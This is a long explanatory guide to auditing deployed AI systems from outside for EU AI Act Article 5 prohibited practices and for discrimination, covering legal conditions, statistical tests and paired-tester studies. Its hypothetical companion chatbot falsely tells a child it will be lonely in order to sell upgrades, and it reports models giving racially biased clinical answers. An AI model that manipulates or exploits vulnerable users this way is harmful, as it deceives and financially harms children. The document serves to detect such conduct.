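# Detecting prohibited AI practices from outside, using only observable outputs

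## What the law bans and what an outsider can observe

An outside audit, also called a black-box audit, is a test of a deployed AI system by people who can see only its inputs and outputs. Journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators run these audits when they suspect that a system breaks the law but cannot inspect its code, its training data or the company's files. The two most relevant bodies of law are the European Union's AI Act and equality law. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, known as prohibited practices. Equality law, which is much older, forbids unequal treatment in areas such as work and housing, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

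In a hypothetical case, a mother reads the chat log of her twelve-year-old son's companion app, a chatbot that acts like a friend. The app told him it would be lonely when he logged off, then offered a paid upgrade so that it could remember him. He used her card to buy it and several more upgrades. She suspects that the company is using its chatbot to exploit children, which Article 5 forbids. She has the messages and the receipts, but not the instructions the company gave the chatbot, its tests on young users, or any email in which a manager decided to sell upgrades this way.

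The same difficulty arises with decisions about people. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone unfairly lost out in a job application or a claim for public benefits.

An outsider must also identify whom to accuse. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The maker of the companion app is a provider, even if another company's model generates the text. A letting agency that filters applicants with bought software is a deployer. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer,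 so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under criminal law, while the maker of the app used to create it may fall under Article 5.

Most of the bans cover both selling and using a system, but the ban on live facial recognition by police covers only use. Four others, on crime prediction, face databases, emotion recognition and biometric sorting, apply to a company that puts a system into service only if it does so "for this specific purpose". Some evidence of purpose is public, because the Act's definition of a system's intended purpose draws on the provider's sales material and instructions for use as well as its technical documentation. A screenshot of an advertisement can therefore be significant evidence of what a system is for.

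### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 contained eight bans when it began to apply on 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council added two more in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), after users of the chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts ten prohibited practices, while the Commission counts nine because it treats the two additions as one.

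Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) cover influencing people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Of the two added points, (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Point (c) bans social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly because of the score. Point (d) bans predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

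The remaining four mostly concern faces, voices and bodies. Point (e) bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. Point (f) bans inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Point (g) bans using biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Point (h) bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places, except to find victims or missing persons, prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in certain serious crimes.

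The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give official guidance on the original eight prohibitions. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. Guidance on the two additions exists only in draft, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on it until 8 January 2027.

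### Manipulation and exploitation, condition by condition

The mother's suspicion could fall under point (a) or point (b), and both consist of cumulative conditions. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page summary of the manipulation ban from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government, stresses that every condition must hold. If one fails, the ban does not apply, however unpleasant the system. For point (a) the conditions are these:

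1. The system deploys a technique of the listed kind. It is either subliminal, working beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of material distortion. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, enough to change what they do.
3. A causal link runs from the impairment to the decision: without it, the person would have decided otherwise.
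4. The result is significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or such harm is reasonably likely. This makes a second causal link, from the distorted behaviour to the harm.

The chat log is good evidence on the first condition because it contains the chatbot's claim that it will be lonely, which is false because chatbots don't get lonely. But an outsider can't tell from the log whether the company meant the chatbot to talk like this or whether the habit emerged unplanned from training. This matters because the first condition includes the word "purposefully". The second condition can be met by either an objective or an effect, so proof of the effect is enough.

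The second and third conditions are harder to establish because they compare what the boy did with what he would have done with a different chatbot. His log shows only what he did. Evidence of what he would have done otherwise has to come from comparing many users, some exposed to the technique and some not. A researcher's fake account can show only how the system treats a user who looks like a child. It is little help with these two conditions because a script has no judgment to impair.

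An accuser doesn't have to wait for harm to occur, because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", but the harm must be significant. The Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion and manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. One child's spending on upgrades might well not count as significant. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's summary describes harm as serious either for the individual or because it affects many people. On that reading, the mother's case is stronger if more families can produce similar receipts.

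Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no subliminal or deceptive technique. As in point (a), the system must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, and the distortion must occur in a manner that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Point (b) does not repeat the wording about impaired decisions or about what the person would otherwise have decided.

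Point (b) seems to fit the companion app better, and it is easier to test from outside. A researcher can compare how the app treats a user who appears to be a child with how it treats one who appears to be an adult. If the app brings up loneliness only with the child, that is strong evidence of exploitation. If it does so with both, the test is inconclusive, because a sales pitch aimed at everyone may still work mainly on children.

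### Where discrimination fits

Article 5 is little help to someone who suspects that a program refused them a flat or a job because of their race. The refusal may be plainly unlawful, but usually under equality law.

That law forbids unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as when a letting program rejects an applicant with a Turkish name but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with a German one. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, the program might reject everyone with less than five years of local credit history. Origin isn't one of the criteria, but recent migrants will fail this rule far more often. The nearest American terms are disparate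 treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact.

An outsider has to observe different things to detect direct and indirect discrimination. To detect direct discrimination, a tester changes only the trait and checks whether the answer changes. To detect indirect discrimination, the tester needs outcomes for whole groups. Even a large gap between groups does not prove indirect discrimination, because the landlord may have a sound reason for the rule, and that reason seldom appears in the outputs.

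Coverage also varies by trait and by setting. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 extends beyond employment to social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing. Another directive from the same year, on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, covers only employment and occupation. Separate directives cover sex discrimination. National law in many member states goes further, so refusing someone housing because of their age may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

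Article 5 does not cover these refusals. Points (a) and (b) require that a system distort somebody's behaviour, and rejecting an applicant does not change what the applicant does. Point (g) forbids inferring race from biometric data, but a program can discriminate by name or postcode without using such data. The nearest ban is on social scoring. It covers public and private bodies, and includes scores based on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies when the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour. A benefits agency that rates claimants for years on their social contacts and then cuts payments to those with low ratings comes close to meeting this definition. The Act also requires that the evaluation or classification take place "over a certain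 period of time", so a program that reads one CV and discards it probably falls outside the ban.

The AI Act places most tools of this kind in its high-risk category, which permits them under conditions. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring software in that category. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for such uses by 16 months, to December 2027. They also widened an exception that lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council justified this partly on the grounds that biased eligibility tools could shut some groups out of public services. The exception does not help outside testers, because it applies to providers and deployers and does not oblige those it newly covers to look for bias.

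Equality law and Article 5 can both apply to the same system. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that Article 5(8) leaves the prohibitions in other EU legislation intact.

### What outputs reveal about each ban

For each ban, the table shows which evidence an outsider may be able to collect and which normally stays inside the company.

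| Ban | What outputs can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation and deception | False claims, pressure and hidden cues in what users see; differences in behaviour between users who met the technique and users who did not | Whether the company designed the technique on purpose; what a given user would otherwise have decided |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | Different messages, offers or prices for accounts that signal youth, disability or debt | Whether the system reacts to the vulnerability or to something that goes with it; the harm to real users |
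| (ba) Intimate imagery without consent | Whether ordinary requests produce such images, and how reliably; whether the app has any step for checking consent | Whether the person in the picture consented; which safeguards exist behind the interface |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | Advertising that offers it; whether the system refuses requests. Testers may commit a crime themselves unless national law gives them a defence | The safeguards; whether the operator has a lawful reason, such as a police investigation |
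| (c) Social scoring | Worse treatment that follows a person from one setting into another | Whether a score exists, how long it has run and which data feed it |
| (d) Crime prediction | Repeated police visits, stops or warnings | Whether the prediction rests "solely" on profiling or personality |
| (e) Scraped face databases | That a search with someone's photograph returns pictures from websites | How the company obtained the pictures, and whether the collection was untargeted |
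| (f) Emotion recognition at work or school | Scores or alerts about mood or attention, if staff or pupils can see them; sales material | Whether a score without such a label measures emotion; whether the purpose is medical or safety-related |
| (g) Biometric sorting | Labels that name a sensitive trait; different answers to faces or voices that differ in one trait | Whether the system inferred the trait or reacted to some other feature |
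| (h) Live identification by police | Cameras, public notices, and stops moments after a person walks past | Whether the matching ran live, whom the police were seeking and who authorised it |

The ban on intimate imagery is the most testable from outside, because an outsider can check some of its conditions directly. The provider of a system intended for another purpose breaks the ban if such imagery is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and if reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing. A tester who repeatedly gets such imagery from plain requests has shown that the outcome is reproducible. The tester can't see the safeguards, which may include cleaned training data, refusal training and output filters, but can see when they fail. Providers must also correct misuse that others report to them, so a tester can report a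 fault, wait, and try the same request again.

An image does not show whether the person in it consented, and usually that person is the only witness. The Act requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Recital 12 of the amending regulation calls for systems intended to produce such material to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and anyone who opens the app can see whether it has one. Outputs are weaker evidence against a deployer, because use is unlawful only if the deployer acted for the purpose of making the material, which excludes accidental generation. The ban also does not cover some images, including cartoonish ones and edits that only change the background of an existing picture.

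An audit from October 2026 shows how much an investigator can find in public material. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar content. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual imagery that was still online. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifying app beside a politician's biography or portrait.

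In these cases nobody will seriously argue that the politicians consented. But a finished image on a website does not show which AI system made it or what safeguards that system has. The owner of a gateway page is also not obviously a provider or a deployer, which may be why Shultz and colleagues recommended extending the rules to such sites. Their audit is strong evidence of the harm, but to enforce Article 5, somebody would still have to connect the images to a particular app and its maker.

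The ban on crime prediction is hard to check from outside. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality, and it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Suppose police officers keep visiting a young man at home, and he suspects that software has marked him as a future offender. He would have to prove that the police had no such facts, which he cannot learn from the visits. Heavy patrols on his street would not settle the question either, because the Commission's guidelines put predictions about places outside the ban.

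Outside tests can provide only partial evidence of how a company built its face database. If a search service answers a photograph with pictures of the same person from several websites, the database evidently contains images from the web. The company may have scraped them indiscriminately, bought them or collected them for a narrower purpose, and the search results would look the same in each case. A tester could get stronger evidence by posting a new photograph on a single obscure page and searching for it some months later. A match would show that the company was still collecting images after the ban took effect, including from a page that nobody had a particular reason to visit. This would be good circumstantial evidence of untargeted scraping, though the company's own records would settle the question faster.

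### Enforcement so far

All ten bans carry the same maximum fine. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts it at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two.

Published accounts give two different dates for the start of enforcement. Some date fines from 2 August 2025, while the European Commission wrote in its May 2026 report that the rules on enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026. Both dates come from Article 113 of the Act, which sets different start dates for different chapters. Chapter II, which contains the bans, applied from 2 February 2025, and Chapter XII, on penalties, from 2 August 2025. Chapter IX, which contains the procedures for market surveillance, applied only from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. For a year, therefore, the Act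 provided for fines, but its own procedures for investigating infringements did not yet apply. Chapter IX also contains Article 85, which allows any person with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the authority. The complainant need not be the victim, so a research group can file a complaint based on its own audit.

Many governments were slow to name an authority that could receive such a complaint, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries out of 27 in March 2026. Denmark's parliament passed the necessary law early, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*.

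Even in a country that is ready to enforce the bans, the right authority to contact depends on the ban and the company. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* assigns manipulation, exploitation, social scoring, face databases and emotion recognition to the digital agency itself, and crime prediction and biometric sorting to the Danish data protection authority. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive charge of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the Office has four months to agree or explain why it won't.

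Enforcement of Article 5 has barely started. In September 2026 the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, with telemarketing among the sectors it examined (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about incidents at AI laboratories, not a prohibited practice. No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how much outside evidence a regulator will accept as proof of conditions such as material distortion.

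## How a difference in outputs becomes evidence

A letting program that accepts an applicant with a German name and rejects one with a Turkish name, as in the earlier example, may have reacted to the name. But it may also favour whichever application arrives first, or answer the same application differently on different days. One pair of answers can't show which explanation is right, so testers run an experiment in which they change one input, hold the rest fixed, randomly assign the versions to test subjects, and compare the outputs over many repetitions.

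*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes studies that rigorously measure an algorithm's influence from those that only bring a new problem to light. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), the plan for a measuring study covers the outcome, the input to change, a baseline for comparison, sources of noise, and confounders, which are any other differences between the groups that could affect the result.

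Random assignment prevents bias even from confounders that nobody thought of. If the tester always sends the application with the German name first, a preference for early applications will look like a preference for German names. If a coin toss decides the order for each flat, early arrival helps each name about equally often, so it adds noise, which a larger sample can overcome, but no bias. Records from real users lack this protection. Harpenau and colleagues point out that users differ in ways researchers do not observe, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in outputs to any one trait.

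### The noise floor

Before comparing different applicants, a tester should measure the noise floor, which is how often identical applications get different answers. If that happens 10% of the time, a 10% rate of different answers between German and Turkish names is unremarkable.

Chatbots especially need this check because they usually choose their words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for language models, the programs behind chatbots, acting as clinical assistants. They gave one model the same sixteen invented patients ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. On average, 8.7% of the decisions changed between two runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated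 criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. A tester therefore has to measure the floor on the same system and question as the audit.

A chatbot's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Lowering it to zero does not reliably stop a model from contradicting itself. It removed all disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still contradicted itself in 22 of 960 comparisons. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) treats the variation at temperature zero as what remains after the most obvious source of randomness is gone, so ordinary settings may well produce more. In any case, an auditor should test a product at the settings its customers get.

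Some differences between outputs are clearly larger than the variation between repeats of the same prompt. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) measured the overlap between lists of brands that commercial chatbots recommended, on a scale from 0 (no brands in common) to 1 (identical lists). Repeats of the same prompt scored 0.50 to 0.61, while lists for different customer personas scored 0.22 to 0.35.

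Some differences barely exceed the variation from repeating the same input. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description changed 5. The pilot also shows how easily a comparison can fail to hold everything else fixed. After the model declined a request about the reference patient, the team reissued it with extra wording but did not add that wording for the other patients. Any gap in the two drug decisions could have come from the extra wording.

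A result within the floor does not show that a system is fair. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 30% of runs for one patient and in 40% for another. Two runs for the first patient disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and two runs for the second disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so the average floor is 45%. A run for the first patient disagrees with a run for the second 46% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). That is only one point above the floor, although the recommendation rates differ by ten points. In general, a difference in rates adds only its square to the rate of changed answers, and here 0.1 squared is 0.01. Counting changed answers is therefore a weak test, and it is better to count how many changed in each direction.

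### A paired test worked through

Suppose testers send two applications to each of 200 letting agents. Tester A has a German name and tester B a Turkish one. The applications are otherwise equivalent, and a coin toss decides which goes first. These are the invented results:

| | B invited | B not invited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A invited | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| A not invited | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

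In 158 pairs both testers got the same answer, so those pairs favour neither. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a fair coin. On average, 42 tosses give 21 heads, with a variance of 42 × ½ × ½ = 10.5. Tester A was the only one invited in 30 pairs, 9 more than expected. Squaring that excess and dividing by the variance gives 81 / 10.5, or about 7.7. If *b* is the number of pairs that favour only A and *c* the number that favour only B, the same calculation simplifies to:

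(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the name has no effect, this statistic approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It would then reach 7.7 only about five times in a thousand, so the p-value is about 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The test has several versions. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities and gives 0.008 in this example. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.005. The choice can matter in a close case. In one medical study they reanalysed, with eight split pairs, the p-value was 0.034 by the ordinary formula and 0.070 by the exact version. A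 tester should choose the version before seeing the data, or an opponent will suspect that the result determined the choice.

The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Tester A received 120 invitations and tester B 102, a gap of 18 in 200, or 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 3 to 15 points. Pairing lowered the p-value considerably. If the testers had instead sent single applications to 400 different agents and found the same rates of 60% and 51%, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

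This result is strong evidence that the name affected invitations among these agents, which is most of what a claimant needs to suggest direct discrimination. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if names made no difference, not the probability that the agents are innocent. The 9-point gap doesn't mean that 9% of agents discriminate, because some may favour Turkish names and partly cancel out others who favour German ones. The test also can't identify which agents discriminated, because chance alone will split some pairs. Identifying a particular agent takes repeated tests of that agent. The test can't detect indirect discrimination either. For example, a rule about local credit history would affect both testers equally if their applications showed the same history.

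*Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that researchers can at best signal a trait such as race, so an agent may have taken the name as a sign of social class instead. The chapter adds that this would not make the treatment morally acceptable, but a respondent in court could still raise it.

### The permutation test and Google's job ads

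McNemar's test needs a yes or no from each half of a pair, but many systems produce more complex outputs, such as a page of advertisements. A permutation test can handle any output that a tester can turn into a score. If the changed input had no effect, the labels on the two groups are arbitrary, and shuffling them should fairly often produce scores as high as the one from the original labels.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used this test to study Google's advertising. Their tool, AdFisher, ran automated browsers, called agents, that started with no browsing history. In May 2014 they used it to test whether a user's stated gender affected the ads shown to someone looking for work:

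1. AdFisher ran 100 blocks of ten agents. The agents in a block ran at the same time on the same machine, because ads change from hour to hour.
2. Within each block, chance assigned half the agents to set their gender to female on Google's Ad Settings page and half to set it to male.
3. Every agent visited 100 popular employment websites and then collected the Google ads on the website of the *Times of India*.
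4. AdFisher used the ads of 900 agents to train a classifier, a program that guessed an agent's gender from its ads. It then tried the classifier on the remaining 100 agents. The score was the share of correct guesses, which was 93%. Pure guessing would give about 50%.
5. AdFisher shuffled the gender labels of those 100 agents within their blocks and calculated the score again. It did this a million times.
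6. The p-value was the share of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels.

Ten agents can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so ten blocks allow roughly 10²⁴ arrangements. That is too many to try, so AdFisher tested a random million. It reported a cautious upper limit of 0.0000053 for the p-value, the value obtained when none of a million shuffles matches the real score.

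The classifier's two strongest signs of a male agent were ads from a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the male agents and 318 times to the female ones.

In July the team ran three variations of the experiment, and all were inconclusive. In the variation that repeated the May design, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male agents, but that was too few for a significant result. This doesn't refute the May finding, because the ads behind it had almost disappeared. It does show that findings about a system that changes between tests should include the date of the test.

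Another experiment is closer to the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the agents visited websites about substance abuse, and the other half did nothing. The first group then saw ads for one rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, and the second group never saw them. Google's settings page, which was supposed to show users the interests Google had inferred, listed nothing for either group. Datta and colleagues suspected that the centre was advertising to people who had visited its website, which was on the agents' list. Their test shows that the visits caused the ads, but not that anyone had classified the visitors as addicts.

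The same limit applies to the job ads. The team ran 21 experiments with 17,370 agents and more than 600,000 ads, but could not tell whether Google, an advertiser or an interaction between them had caused a difference. An algorithm that maximised clicks could have produced the gap in job ads without anyone intending it. The experiment is good evidence of unequal treatment, but a claimant would need other evidence to show who was responsible.

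### Sample size, repeated looks and many comparisons

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. In the letting example, 200 pairs give about 80% power to detect a 9-point gap, assuming that about a fifth of pairs split. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 810 pairs, because the number needed rises roughly fourfold each time the gap halves. A very small test can't reach statistical significance, because even if four pairs split and all four favour A, the exact p-value is 0.125.

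Small pilots are also a poor basis for planning an audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues first estimated a noise floor of 13.6% from four invented patients. At that rate, an audit would need 184 cases to expect 25 split pairs by chance. Their later estimate of 8.7%, from sixteen patients, raised the number of cases needed to 289.

Checking the results as they come in can mislead testers. Someone who calculates a p-value after every 40 pairs, up to 200, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has five chances of a false alarm, which raises the overall risk from 5% to about 14%. The usual remedy is to fix the number of pairs in advance or to set a stricter threshold for each check. AdFisher's designers avoided the problem by analysing each set of test data only once.

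Making many comparisons creates a similar risk. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave language models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied through a name. They compared each identity with a White man in the same case, across 24 configurations of 17 models. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and any one of those could have been reported as evidence of bias. None remained significant after a correction for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among reported results.

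Holm's method is a stricter correction that suits a small number of tests. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until a result is no longer significant. AdFisher's designers ran five experiments on gender, so they multiplied the smallest p-value, 0.0000053, by five to get 0.0000265, which was still significant. The next p-value, 0.12, became 0.48 when multiplied by four, so the procedure stopped. Young and Matthews also applied Holm's method separately to each small group of seven comparisons. Six differences then remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Whether a difference remains significant can depend on which comparisons the tester groups together, so it is best to choose the groups beforehand too.

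Finally, a large number of answers may contain much less independent evidence than it seems to. Suppose a tester creates 20 fake accounts and asks ten questions from each. If the system has built a profile of each account, its ten answers to that account will tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same account, the 200 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). Answers collected on the same day have the same weakness, because a software update or an advertising campaign may affect them all. The tester can average the answers for each account and analyse the 20 averages. The tester should also run both versions of the test on every day of the study.

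Young and Matthews faced this problem in the part of their audit that used only six medical cases. They had at least 30 pairs of answers for each identity, but those pairs were variations on the same six stories. To test at the level of cases, they calculated one average difference per case and ran a permutation test that flipped the signs of these averages in every possible combination. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. After Holm's correction for seven identities, no result could have been significant, however biased the model. They therefore relied mainly on a separate set of 50 cases.

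### What a clean result means

Suppose a tester sends 300 probes to the companion app from separate accounts that appear to belong to children, and none of the replies breaks the rules. The true rate of violations could still be about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean replies would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make this result less likely, so 1% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

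The general shortcut is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. In an app with 100,000 conversations a day with children, a 1% violation rate would mean 1,000 violations a day.

The rule works only if the tester would recognise every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no harm. If the person or program checking the app's replies misses half the violations, the limit in this example doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones the tester tried, so three hundred polite questions about homework reveal little about how the app treats a child who says at midnight that she has no friends.

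A comparison that finds no difference needs similar care, because a p-value above 0.05 may only mean that the test was too small. To show that two groups get practically the same treatment, a tester must decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the plausible range of differences lies entirely below it. Young and Matthews showed this for pain ratings, where all 574 differences were within one point on a ten-point scale, but not for every opioid decision. In the part of their study with six cases, they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

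Their opioid test was also easy to pass. Nine of the 17 configurations in the larger set of cases offered the drug to the White male patient at least 95% of the time. When a system approves nearly everyone, a test reveals little about whom it would refuse in a harder case. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a passed test as a certificate of fairness. A company that cites a clean audit in its defence should at least be able to say how large a difference the audit could have missed.

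## Matched testers and matched applications

The 200 pairs of applications to letting agents were a paired-tester audit, which compares how the same system treats two people or two applications that are alike except for one trait. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered the method in the 1970s with testers who posed as tenants and home buyers. Researchers later replaced the testers with written applications, and now use much the same design to test chatbots, price calculators and programs that screen CVs.

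### Two testers, one home

Turner, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, describe the department's fourth national study, with more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test followed the same steps:

1. The researchers chose a home at random from recent advertisements.
2. They paired a White tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and a similar age, and gave both of them finances that clearly qualified them for the home.
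3. Each tester contacted the agent to make an appointment, asked in person what was available, and then asked to see it.
4. Each tester independently recorded every home that the agent mentioned or showed.
5. The researchers compared the two records.

Testers also need a script, because a difference in manner could affect the result. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes how Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman prepared 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were aged 28 to 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and had memorised answers to the questions a dealer was likely to ask. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than their final offers to White men.

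In the housing study, agents rarely refused anyone an appointment, and most of the differences appeared later. Black renters heard about 11.4% fewer homes than the White testers paired with them and saw 4.2% fewer. For Black home buyers, the gaps were 17.0% for homes they heard about and 17.7% for homes they saw.

Two matched testers can be treated differently by chance. In one test, an agent showed a White tester two flats, and two hours later the same office told a Hispanic tester that nothing was available. The office may have discriminated, or other people may have taken the flats in between. Turner and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the White tester. Chance should favour each about equally often, so the subtraction removes its effect. It may also remove some real discrimination against White testers, which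 makes the result a conservative estimate.

The researchers also checked whether agents could have known a tester's ethnicity. Three coders guessed it from the tester's name and recorded voice, and three others also saw a photograph. Minority renters whom the coders could identify as Black, Hispanic or Asian saw fewer homes than those the coders took for White. This is good evidence that agents were reacting to ethnicity. It also means an audit will underestimate discrimination if it uses testers whose ethnicity is hard to identify.

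The Department of Justice has used such tests to enforce fair-housing law since 1992, according to its *Fair Housing Testing Program* page, using volunteers from its own staff as well as private fair-housing groups. It has used the evidence to resolve 111 cases and recover more than $15.3 million. In most of these cases, it accused agents of misrepresenting which homes were available or of offering different terms.

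### The experiment on large employers

Even a well-trained tester may behave differently from a partner in ways that nobody notices. Written applications avoid this problem because names can be assigned to CVs at random. In the best-known such experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied for 1,112 jobs in Boston and Chicago, sending each employer two CVs with distinctively White names and two with distinctively Black names. Employers called back 9.4% of the applicants with White names and 6.3% of those with Black names.

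That result describes a labour market, but a regulator needs to know which employers to investigate. Kline, Rose and Walters designed a much larger experiment to identify them in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They chose 108 large companies whose hiring websites were easy to use and regularly advertised entry-level jobs. They aimed to apply for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that the results would not depend on one prejudiced manager.

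The team planned to send each job eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. In every pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The team also randomly varied sex, age and other traits, and gave every applicant a local school and two or three relevant past jobs. It then monitored the applicants' phone numbers and email addresses for 30 days.

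Between October 2019 and 2021, the team sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but it varied even more between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an audit of the whole market would have found almost no gap.

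Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 of the companies discriminated against Black applicants. They set the false discovery rate at 5%, so they would expect at least 22 of the 23 accusations to be correct. They could be this confident about individual companies because they had sent most of them close to 1,000 applications. But their experiment measured only the first contact. An employer that treats everyone equally at that stage may still discriminate at interview, or against applicants with better or worse qualifications than the invented ones.

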